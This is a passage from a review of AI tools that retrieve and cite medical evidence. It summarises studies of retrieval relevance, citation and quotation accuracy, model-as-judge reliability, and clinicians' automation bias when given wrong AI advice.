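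They also did not fix the searches that had failed entirely. One child had ehrlichiosis, an infection spread by ticks. The model's first answer favoured a different infection, parvovirus B19, so the search was for parvovirus and found nothing on the right disease. A doctor who also suspected parvovirus would have received real passages about it and had little reason to doubt the diagnosis. With only 27 cases, however, a difference of one failure could easily be due to chance.

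The effect on answers depended on the strength of the model. Across 2,374 exam questions, rewriting and filtering gave higher accuracy than plain retrieval for all nine models tested. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.6 points higher with rewriting and filtering than with no search. GPT-5.4, the strongest model tested, scored 82.5% without search, 79.9% with plain retrieval and 81.5% with rewriting and filtering. For a model like that, on questions of general medicine, the remaining reason to search is to give the reader a source to check, but 36.3% of the passages cited after rewriting and filtering were still irrelevant.

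### Choosing lines from hospital guidelines

Clinicians gave much higher ratings when the corpus was small. In *SafeLLM*, Ive and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on 96 questions about 24 topics in acute care, using guidelines from University College London Hospital. Hospitals can download the model and run it on their own machines.

The researchers compared the line-number method with the stricter one, which keeps only the smallest sufficient set of sentences. They named the stricter method "Safety" because the set had to include anything critical to safety. Three clinicians compared each output with the original guideline, so they could see what it left out as well as what it included.

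| Rating | Line selection | "Safety" variant |
|---|---|---|
| Very relevant | 69.8% | 85.4% |
| Relevant | 26.0% | 8.3% |
| Irrelevant | 4.2% | 6.2% |
| Just right | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Minor omission | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
| Minor addition | 22.9% | 12.5% |
| Major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |

The "Safety" variant gave many more answers that the clinicians rated very relevant, but one in six left out something major. Asked how to treat pericarditis, it gave the main drugs but omitted the medicine that protects the stomach, advice on side effects and cardiology follow-up. A doctor on a ward would see the crisp, relevant text but not what was missing, and would quite possibly prefer this tool to the better one.

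Line selection avoided major omissions largely by showing more text. Its outputs averaged 109 words, compared with 45 for the variant, and the extra words take perhaps 20 seconds to read. For questions about urgent treatment, avoiding major omissions seems well worth that time.

The finding of no major omissions needs qualification. With 96 questions, a tool whose true rate was 3% would have about a one-in-twenty chance of showing none. The clinicians also gave each answer a single label for completeness, so an answer with several unneeded lines and one missing line could appear in the table as an addition. Four of the answers were irrelevant and presumably left out what the doctor needed, although the clinicians labelled none of them a major omission. A cautious hospital would count these four as failures, which gives a rate of about 4%.

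The raters were also not independent, since all three were authors of the paper and one had helped write the questions and reference answers. On the 12 questions that all three rated, they were unanimous about relevance for only 3 and about completeness for 6. Most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings, such as "relevant" and "very relevant". That is reassuring about the broad result, but the paper's main claim depends on the distinction between minor and major omissions, which are also neighbouring ratings.

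### How the reference answers change the score

Ive and colleagues also scored the outputs automatically by word recall, the share of words in a reference answer that appear in the tool's output. Line selection scored 0.94 on the London guidelines. On six guidelines from Somerset NHS Foundation Trust, mostly about complications of cancer treatment, the same method and model scored 0.57.

Much of the difference comes from how the reference answers were written. For London, the researchers assembled each answer from lines of the guideline, so a tool that also returns guideline lines can match it word for word. For Somerset, clinicians wrote the answers in their own words. If the guideline reads "Withhold metformin" and the clinician writes "Stop metformin", a perfect extract has a word recall of 0.50.

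The Somerset guidelines are also about four times as long, which makes the right lines harder to find. Two results suggest that length matters less than wording. The NICE guidelines in the study are longer still, but their reference answers came from guideline paragraphs, and line selection scored between 0.85 and 0.94 on them with three other models. And when software first narrowed the Somerset guidelines to the most likely sections, word recall only rose from 0.57 to 0.65. As estimates of how much needed content the tool shows, 0.94 is therefore probably too high and 0.57 is probably much too low.

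Scoring against a single reference answer can mislead even when it doesn't rely on counting words. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, tested nine models on questions about long patient records. Physicians checked alternative readings of 100 of the questions, such as one limited to a particular period, and found at least one valid alternative for 87. Scoring each response against the valid answer that suited it best raised the share of expected facts it contained by 0.12 on average. This scoring is optimistic, but the increase shows how much of an apparent omission can be a difference of interpretation.

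### Why the results differ so much

Kim and colleagues rated nearly four in five passages irrelevant, while Ive and colleagues rated one answer in twenty-five irrelevant. Part of the gap arises because one study counted passages and the other counted answers. Comparing by question is fairer, and by that measure 31% of Kim's searches found nothing relevant. Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic large language models improve retrieval-based radiology question answering*, searched Radiopaedia, a reference site for radiologists, to answer 104 questions. One radiologist applied a stricter standard, rejecting any retrieved material that contained a single incorrect or off-topic element, and judged the material relevant for 48 questions (46%).

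The corpora differed greatly in size. The London guidelines contain 18,578 words, which a person could read in an hour or two. The literature search covered tens of millions of articles and passages, many of them similar in subject to the right one but useless for the question.

There is little direct evidence that a smaller, better-chosen corpus helps. DiGiacomo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demo*, compared a corpus of one guideline and three systematic reviews on Long COVID with several others, including the whole of PubMed. Answers based on the four documents won between 57.5% and 65% of the overall comparisons. With only 20 questions, that is about 12 or 13 wins, which could be luck, and GPT-4o was the only judge. The clinical review of the answers is more persuasive. The PubMed version relied on a review that had taken its advice from other diseases to endorse exercise training, although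 specialists warn that standard exercise programmes can make Long COVID worse.

The type of question probably matters as much as the size of the corpus. Ward doctors' questions usually name the condition, as in "Which blood tests are essential in acute kidney injury?", so the right guideline is easy to find. The exam-style questions didn't name the condition, and their coverage was about half that of the patients' questions with the same corpus and search program.

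This difficulty persists with current models. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) had Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, look up guideline documents for 3,200 clinical scenarios. In cases about differential diagnosis, where the task is to work out which disease a patient has, the model retrieved the right document only 56.1% of the time, even when it could fetch up to five. Precision, the share of retrieved documents that were right, fell over all the scenarios from 58.3% with one document to 19.2% with a limit of nine, mostly because only one document counted as right for each scenario.

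Patient records present a similar problem when the answer is scattered. In tests by Cahoon and colleagues, recall was 0.10 to 0.20 lower for questions that needed facts from several sources than for questions with a single source, depending on the search method.

Newer models appear to fabricate much less evidence than older ones, but omissions remain common. The two models from 2023 invented 4.9% and 9.4% of the evidence they reported from patients' notes. When Cahoon and colleagues checked a sample of responses from newer models, 99.2% of the stated facts were faithful to the record. But the best of those models, Claude Opus 4.7, included only 78% of the facts in the reference answers, partly because scoring against a single reference is strict. The tasks and scoring differed too much between the older and newer models for an exact comparison.

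Newer language models could not have improved Kim's figure of 21.8%, because a separate search program chose the 16 passages before any language model saw them. Roberts and colleagues expect such search programs to improve more slowly than the models that read their results. This limit doesn't apply when a model searches a ward guideline, because the whole document fits into its prompt. With a decades-long patient record or the journal literature, the model still reads only what the first search selects.

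## Audits of citations and quotations

Tools such as OpenEvidence attach sources to their answers so that a clinician can check them. An audit can test whether each source exists, whether each quotation matches its source word for word, and whether the cited text fully supports the claim. A tool can pass the first two tests and fail the third. Suppose an answer says "Give IV fluids to patients with acute kidney injury" and quotes "Give IV fluids" from the ten-line guideline used earlier. The quotation matches the source, but the guideline's line continues "if the patient is dehydrated", so it does not support the claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds the question of whether the source suits the reader's purpose, given its date, study design and population. The audits in this section mostly do not address that question.

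### Whether the source exists

Early chatbots were known for inventing references. An abstract reprinted in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* cites earlier estimates that language models fabricated 30% to 69% of the biomedical references they generated. Those figures are now mainly of historical interest for tools that search before they answer.

General-purpose products still have the problem, though. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) examined more than 220,000 web addresses cited by models and research agents. Between 3% and 13% had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, and so probably never existed, but some may have been real pages that the archive missed.

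Medical search products can do much better. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave the tool 150 standard prompts and examined all 4,979 citations it returned. They confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts. Most of the references were recent and came from high-impact journals. This is strong evidence that the tool's references exist, but the study did not test whether they supported its clinical claims. With about 33 references per answer, a clinician could not realistically check that either.

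A reference can also be real but unrelated to the claim. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), researchers told models to give a PubMed identification number for every clinical claim about rare diseases. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 577 different numbers, but 78.9% led to papers in unrelated fields and only 15.3% to clinically relevant ones. PubMed holds tens of millions of numbered records, so a plausible number will usually belong to some paper. A clinician who checked only that the number worked would be falsely reassured.

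### Whether the source supports the answer

*SourceCheckup*, which Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, was an early large audit of whether the sources models cite support their statements. GPT-4 wrote one question from each of 1,200 web pages, drawn in equal numbers from the Mayo Clinic's patient information, UpToDate (a reference work for clinicians), and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. Five models answered the questions and listed their sources. GPT-4 then split each answer into single statements and compared every statement with every source in that answer. A statement passed if any of those sources supported it.

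| Model, January 2024 | Links that worked | Statements with support | Answers with support for every statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99.2% | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 42.2% | 22.7% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62.1% | 25.2% | 13.7% |
| Mistral Medium | 53.6% | 21.9% | 12.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 41.3% | 14.3% | 7.6% |

All five models are long out of date. Still, web search almost eliminated dead links while leaving three statements in ten without support. Part of that shortfall arose because GPT-4 with search gave no sources at all in more than 20% of its answers. Excluding those, at least two-thirds of its answers had support for every statement. The figure also varied with the type of question. It was close to 80% for questions written from Mayo Clinic pages and about 30% for those from Reddit, which were more open-ended and often needed several sources.

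Wu and colleagues note that a system could get a perfect score by quoting known sources verbatim, as a search engine does. A tool that finds passages would therefore pass this audit even if the passages were no use to the doctor who asked.

In *MedCite*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) tried to improve models' citations. They measured recall, the share of statements that the cited papers together fully support, and precision, the share of citations that at least partly support their statement. When GPT-4o cited PubMed papers as it wrote, recall was 53.9% and precision 57.3% on a standard set of biomedical yes-or-no questions. MedCite then searched again for each finished statement and had the model choose among the results. Combining these citations with the original ones raised recall to 84.9% and precision to 83.9%.

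A search run after the answer is written is a search for support for whatever the model wrote, even if it is wrong. On a second set of questions, GPT-4o answered from memory and got 50.6% right, yet the papers found afterwards fully supported 75.9% of its statements. A wrong answer can consist largely of true, well-sourced statements that do not bear on the question. When the model also searched before writing, 75.6% of its answers were right.

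In a test with a smaller model, keyword search also found better citations than embedding search, with a recall of 77.5% against 65.9%. For a statement about chlorotoxin, embedding search returned a paper on calitoxin, a different toxin. This resembles the confusion between similar drug names described earlier.

### Following fourteen models' claims to their quotations

A citation to a whole paper leaves the reader to find the relevant line. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked for a quotation with every claim, and tested separately whether the quotation was exact and whether it supported the claim. Their corpus consisted of three American Heart Association guidelines, on preventing cardiovascular disease, high blood pressure and cholesterol, and the American Diabetes Association's standards of care. GPT-4o-mini wrote three questions for each of 74 subsections, 222 in total. One asked for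 a fact, one described a patient, and one asked how to discuss the subject with a patient.

All fourteen models received the same guideline sections, so differences in search could not affect the comparison. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the sections from summaries, as described earlier. In a separate test, its selection included the section the question came from for 91.9% of questions, compared with 89.2% for the top ten results of embedding search.

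The models had to answer in two or three short sentences and put a verbatim quotation after each claim. Software checked whether each claim had a quotation and whether the quotation was in the named section. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then judged how much of the claim the quotation supported, seeing only the question, the claim and its quotations. The table gives the share of each model's claims that passed each stage. The last column adds claims for which a later search of the same sections found support.

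| Model | Has a quotation | Quotation is verbatim | At least partly supported | Fully supported | After second search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98.5% | 97.6% | 97.4% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.1% | 66.8% | 90.0% |
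| GPT-5.4-mini | 100.0% | 96.5% | 96.1% | 60.3% | 92.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.5% | 97.9% | 97.9% | 59.2% | 91.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.0% | 94.5% | 93.6% | 36.4% | 86.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 92.1% | 90.2% | 88.5% | 36.3% | 81.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
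| GLM-4.7-Flash | 66.1% | 55.2% | 50.7% | 21.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.6% | 36.3% | 31.8% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

The best four models fully supported between 72% and 78% of their claims. For the three weakest, most claims failed an earlier check because the models left out quotations or altered them. GPT-4.1-mini tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, and the scoring credited them only to the last claim.

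A quotation can match its source exactly without fully supporting the claim it accompanies. All 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotations matched their sources. It made 658 claims, 645 of them with a quotation. The quotations fully supported 244 of those claims, partly supported 399 and did not support 2.

### Why exact quotations fell short

One of Opus 5's partly supported claims was that a pregnant patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily "from 12 weeks' gestation" to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. The quotation covers the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not when to start. A midwife could confirm the rest at a glance but would have to open the guideline to check the timing. Similarly, GLM-5.2 gave dose ranges for two statins, which lower cholesterol, and attached a quotation that names both drugs but includes no doses.

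Of the 401 claims that Opus 5's quotations did not fully support, 347 added a point that the quotation left out, and the other 54 overstated a point that it did make. In 40 of these 54, the model made a recommendation stronger, for example by turning "may consider" into "should". In 9 it widened the group of patients, and in 5 it presented an association as a cause. These overstatements are more worrying than the additions because the quotation looks as if it matches, and quoting more of the guideline would only confirm that the claim is overstated. Overstatements like these make up about 8% of Opus 5's quoted claims, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.4. Only 2 of the 7,049 quoted claims from all fourteen models were outright contradictions.

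Sentence length explains some of the difference between models. A long sentence has more points to support, and just over half of Opus 5's quoted claims were at least 35 words long. But among claims under 25 words, Opus 5 fully supported 59.3%, against 81.0% for GPT-5.4.

The prompt also explains some of the low rate of full support, because it asked for a short quotation. When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for a quotation that supported every point of the claim, full support rose to 54.0% for Opus 5 and 88.6% for GPT-5-mini, and quotations became about a quarter longer on average. The original figure for Opus 5, 37.1%, was also the lowest of three runs with the same prompt; the other two gave 43.4% and 43.2%. A fairer summary of this model is about 40% for short quotations and somewhat over 50% with better instructions.

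Opus 5 had usually read the missing evidence but failed to quote it. Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash search the sections each model had read for text that would support the whole claim. It found such text for 316 of the 345 Opus 5 claims it checked, which raises that model's supported share from 37.1% to 85.1%. A product could run this second search before showing the answer. However, software confirmed only that the new quotations were verbatim. DeepSeek-V4-Flash itself judged whether they supported the claims, so 85.1% may be too high.

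Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that checked about 32,000 claims in medical publications against their cited sources. They estimate that 16.9% of such claims misrepresent the source in some way, 8.0% seriously, with no improvement since the 1980s. By comparison, about 15% of Opus 5's claims and 7% of GPT-5.4's still lacked full support after the second search. Models with access to the right guideline may therefore be about as reliable as medical authors, or better, though the studies counted errors differently and the medical authors had a far larger literature to cite.

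Zhang and colleagues describe their test as close to a best case, because the guidelines contained an answer to every question. Doctors often ask questions that have no such ready answer. In *Introducing Answered with Evidence*, Baldwin, Dinh and colleagues (2025) tested 2,972 questions that physicians and researchers had sent to Atropos Health, a company that produces evidence on request. An answer passed if the retrieved text directly answered the question and the answer stayed within that text. System, a commercial tool that searches PubMed, passed on 44.6%. Perplexity, limited to academic publications, passed on 21.3% of a smaller sample, and Atropos's own library passed on 50.1%. These percentages deserve little weight, because Atropos ran the test, a single model judged the answers, and people probably send the company questions that the literature answers badly. But some of the failed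 answers accurately reported a real paper about a related question, a kind of failure that Zhang's questions could not produce.

### How far to trust a model as judge

These audits covered too many claims for people to read them all, so models did most of the judging. To check DeepSeek-V4-Flash, two of the paper's authors independently labelled 70 claims it had judged, without seeing its verdicts. One agreed with it on 91.4% and the other on 88.6%, about as often as they agreed with each other. In every disagreement, the person was more generous than the model. Of 30 claims that the model called partly supported, one person considered 4 fully supported and the other 5. If the same proportion held for Opus 5's 399 partly supported claims, its share of fully supported claims would rise from 37.1% to about 46%.

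With Grok 4.3 as the judge instead, the share of quoted claims rated fully supported fell from 73.5% to 53.6% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 37.8% to 29.6% for Opus 5. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4 were the top two under all three judges tried, so the ranking at the top is more dependable than the percentages.

Judges differ partly because "fully supports" leaves room for medical common sense. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), two physicians and GPT-5.5 checked 300 cited claims and agreed 91.3% of the time. They disagreed mostly over claims that needed one step of inference. One source listed a drug as "not recommended if eGFR < 30" (eGFR estimates how well the kidneys filter blood), and the claim was that a patient with an eGFR of 72 needed no dose adjustment. Physicians accepted 82% of such inferences and the model accepted 68%. Rejecting this one is defensible, because the quoted line does not mention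 doses, and some drugs need a lower dose well before kidney function falls far enough to make them unsafe.

Older models were worse at judging longer texts. Wang and colleagues compared several models with doctors on whether PubMed papers supported a statement. When the question was whether a paper fully supported the statement, kappa was 0.83 between the doctors, but only 0.41 between GPT-4o and the doctors and 0.62 for the best model. Wang and colleagues call this agreement high, which overstates it. In *SourceCheckup*, GPT-4 matched the majority view of three doctors on 88% of 284 pairs of statements and sources, while the doctors agreed with one another on 85%. Doctors also agreed with GPT-4 on 105 of the 110 statements it had marked as unsupported. Models are probably adequate for comparing tools, but a hospital that needs an error rate for its own tool should have clinicians check a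 sample.

### Readers who take a citation as proof

Franz Ingelfinger, editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, once warned that reference numbers in medical writing may be "no more than the trappings of credibility" (quoted in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*). An experiment with a chatbot supports this. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 members of the public each asked a website ten questions and rated their trust in the answers. GPT-4 wrote every answer, and the site attached zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw random citations taken from other people's questions.

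Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, though relevant citations raised trust more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants held the mouse over a citation number to see the web address on fewer than 10% of the answers that had citations. Those who did gave lower ratings, but this may be because people who already doubted an answer were more likely to check.

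These were lay people asking whatever they liked, so the result may not apply to clinicians. But some doctors describe a similar effect. Primary care physicians interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* said that references gave them a sense of security, and that they judged an answer partly by the reputation of its sources. However, a reputable source may not support the claim that cites it. The guidelines in Zhang's study all came from two leading American medical associations, and some of the claims that quoted them still overstated them.

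### What the audits mean for the premise that the text is real

The first premise of the low-risk argument is that the text a tool shows is real. Software can ensure this for quotations, and Opus 5's perfect record suggests that the check is hardly necessary with the strongest models. But real text can fail to support the claim a tool cites it for, and this failure takes a different form in each kind of tool.

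In an answer-writing tool, the model's sentence can overstate the quotation beside it, for example by turning "may consider" into "should". A passage-finding tool avoids this error because it writes no such sentence, but its quotations can still omit details. If a tool showed only the aspirin quotation, the midwife would see accurate text and would not learn that treatment starts at 12 weeks. The audit counts this claim as partly supported. Without the model's sentence, which mentioned 12 weeks, the detail would be missing and its absence harder to notice. Shown alone, Opus 5's short quotations would omit at least one detail from just over half of its claims. Whole sentences or paragraphs would omit fewer, which is another reason for a passage-finding tool to print complete lines with the surrounding text.

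Published papers can also contain invented references. An audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers found that such references have entered the peer-reviewed literature at an accelerating rate, according to the abstract reprinted by beSpacific. If a tool accurately quoted a sentence containing one, checking the quotation against the paper would not reveal that the reference was false.

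## Whether clinicians check what they are shown

The third premise of the low-risk argument is that a professional reads each passage before acting on it, and the argument depends on that reader noticing when something is wrong. Researchers have tested this by planting errors in a model's advice and counting how many physicians followed it, and by studying what clinicians did with tools already in use. Nearly all of this work concerns tools that write answers, so applying it to tools that find passages requires some inference.

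### Trials that plant wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case they could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendation, their usual reference sources, or both. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

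Three other physicians, who did not know which group each participant was in, scored the reasoning based on the participant's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

| Measure | Sound advice on all six cases | Wrong advice on three |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Cases with the right first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

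After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points. Both understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the averages include three cases in which the two groups saw the same sound advice. If the errors did not affect those cases, the loss in the other three was twice as large. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis would then have been right in about 54% to 62% of the cases with wrong advice, depending on whether the calculation uses the adjusted gap. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the wrong advice did not affect the others, those who consulted it did worse still, and were perhaps right in 40% to 50% of the cases with wrong advice.

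The physicians were well placed to check the advice. They had twelve and a half minutes per case, training in the weaknesses of language models and access to other references, and a doctor on a busy ward usually has less of each. But the cases were written, so a physician who doubted the advice could not go back and examine the patient.

The trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether wrong advice is worse than none. Some of the gap may exist because sound advice helped the comparison group.

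### Wrong advice against no advice

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes another experiment, in which 223 health professionals made simulated diagnoses with and without AI advice. Correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably in terms of odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold). Incorrect advice made participants significantly less accurate than they were unaided, which counts against the premise that clinicians are no worse off when the tool fails.

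The review also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong output more often than others do. The clearest figures on the effect of experience come from an older mammography experiment that did not involve a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

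| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

This result weakens the argument that a professional's review makes a tool safe. The radiologists had the mammogram on screen the whole time and were trained to read it, yet most still moved towards the suggestion. The result is less of a problem for passage-finding tools that show only the evidence, because the radiologists were also shown a verdict they could rely on.

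### Training, warnings and explanations

The Pakistani physicians' 20 hours of training did not prevent the losses, though without an untrained group we cannot know how much it reduced them. A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tests an on-screen warning instead. It assigned 72 physicians with AI training to judge six cases using a model's recommendations, half of which contained deliberate errors. One group saw the recommendations in the usual format. The other group was first shown ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, then saw a colour beside each recommendation showing confidence, with red for low.

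A warning of this kind is only as good as the signal behind it. The obvious signal for a passage-finding tool is its search score, which measures how closely each passage resembles the question. In the earlier NICE example about dissolving clots, the top-scoring recommendation did not cover the patient, so a green label on it would have made matters worse.

The medical education review reports that visual or written explanations for a recommendation do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes raise trust in wrong answers. This fits Fok and Weld's theory that explanations help only when they let people verify the answer. The review also reports that people defer more as checking gets harder, which favours passage-finding tools, since reading a quoted line is easier than searching a whole guideline for it.

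### A trial against ordinary search

Few trials have compared an evidence tool with the way doctors already look things up. In *Real-World Validation of Arkangel AI*, Castano Villegas, Monsalve and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned physicians to use either their usual search methods without AI or Arkangel AI, a conversational tool that retrieves medical sources and writes answers traceable to them. Each physician answered four open-ended questions on each of four clinical cases. Specialists who did not know which group an answer came from scored the answers on six criteria of validity.

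The median score was 2.83 with Arkangel and 2.46 without it, on a scale that appears to end at 3. A randomly chosen Arkangel user would outscore a randomly chosen person searching without it about 79% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in minutes per question or in the number of searches. Ive and colleagues found their guideline chatbot faster than a search by hand, but their timing left out most of the reading.

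The weakness of the Arkangel trial is that only 71 of its 202 physicians finished. Random assignment makes the two groups similar at the start, but they may no longer be similar after nearly two-thirds of the participants leave.

Dropout alone could produce a gap about as large as the observed one. Suppose the tool makes no difference, and each group starts with 50 thorough doctors who would score 2.8 and 50 hurried ones who would score 2.4. In the tool group, 30 thorough and 5 hurried doctors finish, perhaps because the hurried ones won't learn an unfamiliar program. In the other group, 15 thorough and 20 hurried doctors finish. The medians are then 2.8 and 2.4. Dropout could equally have hidden part of a real benefit, if tedium drove the less thorough doctors out of the ordinary search group.

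When Castano Villegas and colleagues also adjusted for the physicians' academic and social backgrounds, Arkangel users had 2.42 times the odds of a more valid response. The confidence interval ran from 0.82 to 7.16, so the data are compatible with anything from a small disadvantage to a very large benefit. It seems safe to say only that physicians who persisted with the tool answered at least as well as those who persisted with ordinary search, in about the same time. The scores measure only the final answers, so they cannot distinguish doctors who read the sources from doctors who copied a good answer.

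In a registered trial at Cambridge Health Alliance, a health system in Massachusetts, residents in medicine and psychiatry write down a question from their own clinical work, put it to OpenEvidence and state their conclusion. They then look up the same question in a standard reference such as PubMed or UpToDate, state a final conclusion and record whether it changed. The trial aims to enroll only 20 residents. The registry entry listed no results when it was last updated in February 2026, and the trial was due to end that September. Because the protocol requires the second look-up, the trial can estimate how often a check would change a decision, but not how often residents check when nobody requires it.

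### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

Records from routine care avoid the artificiality of written cases. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, studied 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of the staff are clinical officers, who are not physicians but can diagnose and prescribe independently. Clinicians could press a button in the electronic record to send the visit notes to GPT-4o and receive written advice. The tool had no search step and no access to Kenyan guidelines. The clinicians' orientation before using it covered its potential for error.

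Clinicians used the tool in 36,670 consultations between July and September 2024. Trained physicians reviewed a random sample of 1,469 and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%), classing 37 as major concerns and 78 as minor. Nearly half involved an unsuitable medicine. Clinicians appeared to follow the advice fully in 25 consultations and partly in 42, so it reached the final notes in 67. They did not act on it in the other 48. Follow-up reviews found no patient who came to harm as a result.

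Clinicians let through 58% of the harmful advice. The comparable figure for helpful advice was only 22%, which appears to come from the tool reducing a risk in 118 of the roughly 540 encounters where the clinician's first notes contained one. In 62% of all encounters, the clinician changed nothing.

Part of the gap between 58% and 22% probably reflects clinicians leaving their notes unchanged, rather than a preference for bad advice. Agweyu and colleagues audited the recommendations classed as major concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. An error of that kind reaches the final notes if the clinician does nothing, whereas a helpful correction reaches them only if the clinician edits the record. The classification also depended on the reviewers' judgement, and one reviewer contributed 10 of the 37 major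 concerns.

Inertia still matters for safety, and clinicians elsewhere also leave sound advice unused. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well by itself. Some of the Kenyan clinicians told interviewers that they lost confidence in the tool when its answers did not suit their setting, for example when it suggested a drug they could not get. Doctors could lose confidence in a passage-finding tool in the same way. Most of the extracts in the study by Ahsan and colleagues were not useful, and a doctor who has discarded that many may skim the rest.

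### What clinicians ask OpenEvidence

The records for OpenEvidence are much larger. Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published the first large study of its use in *JAMA* on 15 October 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that the study covered 952,008 verified US clinicians, 556,200 of them physicians, who asked about 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026, and that monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265.

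What physicians ask about matters for whether they check the answers. *OpenEvidence* (Jeannot, 2026), an article for Swiss doctors, reports that 33.1% of physicians' questions concerned treatment and 13.9% diagnosis, while most published evaluations of such tools concentrate on diagnosis and exam-style questions. The trials described above that planted wrong advice have the same bias, since they all asked participants to diagnose something or rate an image, and none asked for a dose.

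Between 35% and 88% of questions, depending on the specialty, fell outside the clinician's own field. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* quotes Anupam Jena, the study's corresponding author, as saying that physicians are often using AI "in areas where they don't have specific expertise". Jeannot infers that clinicians often use the tool where its answers are hardest for them to verify.

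The highest share of questions from outside the specialty, in emergency medicine, is less alarming than it sounds. Emergency doctors treat heart attacks, overdoses and broken wrists every day, and a system that sorts questions by topic will file most of that work under other specialties. The lower figures are harder to explain this way, since even in the specialty with the smallest share, about a third of questions came from outside the field. People have good reason to look up subjects they don't know, so this is to be expected with any reference tool, but it means that the reviewer the low-risk argument relies on is often not an expert in the subject.

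Physicians within ten years of graduation used OpenEvidence 2.54 times as much as their share of the workforce would predict, and residents and fellows used it 1.84 times as much. The mammography experiment and the medical education review both found that less experienced people were easier to mislead, so the heaviest users may also be the least likely to catch a mistake. The OpenEvidence study did not test this, because it describes what clinicians asked, not whether the answers were right or changed anyone's care.

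An editorial in the same issue by Khera, Bibbins-Domingo and Ross, as summarised by Jeannot, warns that a citation does not guarantee that the tool has interpreted the source properly or that the source applies to the patient. It adds that young doctors use these tools heavily, and that it is unclear whether ready-made summaries strengthen their learning or let them skip the effort that builds clinical judgement. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 88% of the 1,692 respondents were at least mildly concerned about loss of skills, and concern was greater among those early in their careers.

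Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, which licenses content from the JAMA Network and gains from a report of rapid adoption in a leading journal. However, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital led the work with federal funding, and counts of users and questions leave little room for interpretation. The sorting of questions by purpose is more open to interpretation because a language model did it. The medical association's survey also supports the finding of rapid growth. Nearly 40% of its respondents said they used AI for summaries of research and standards of care, 26 percentage points more than in 2024.

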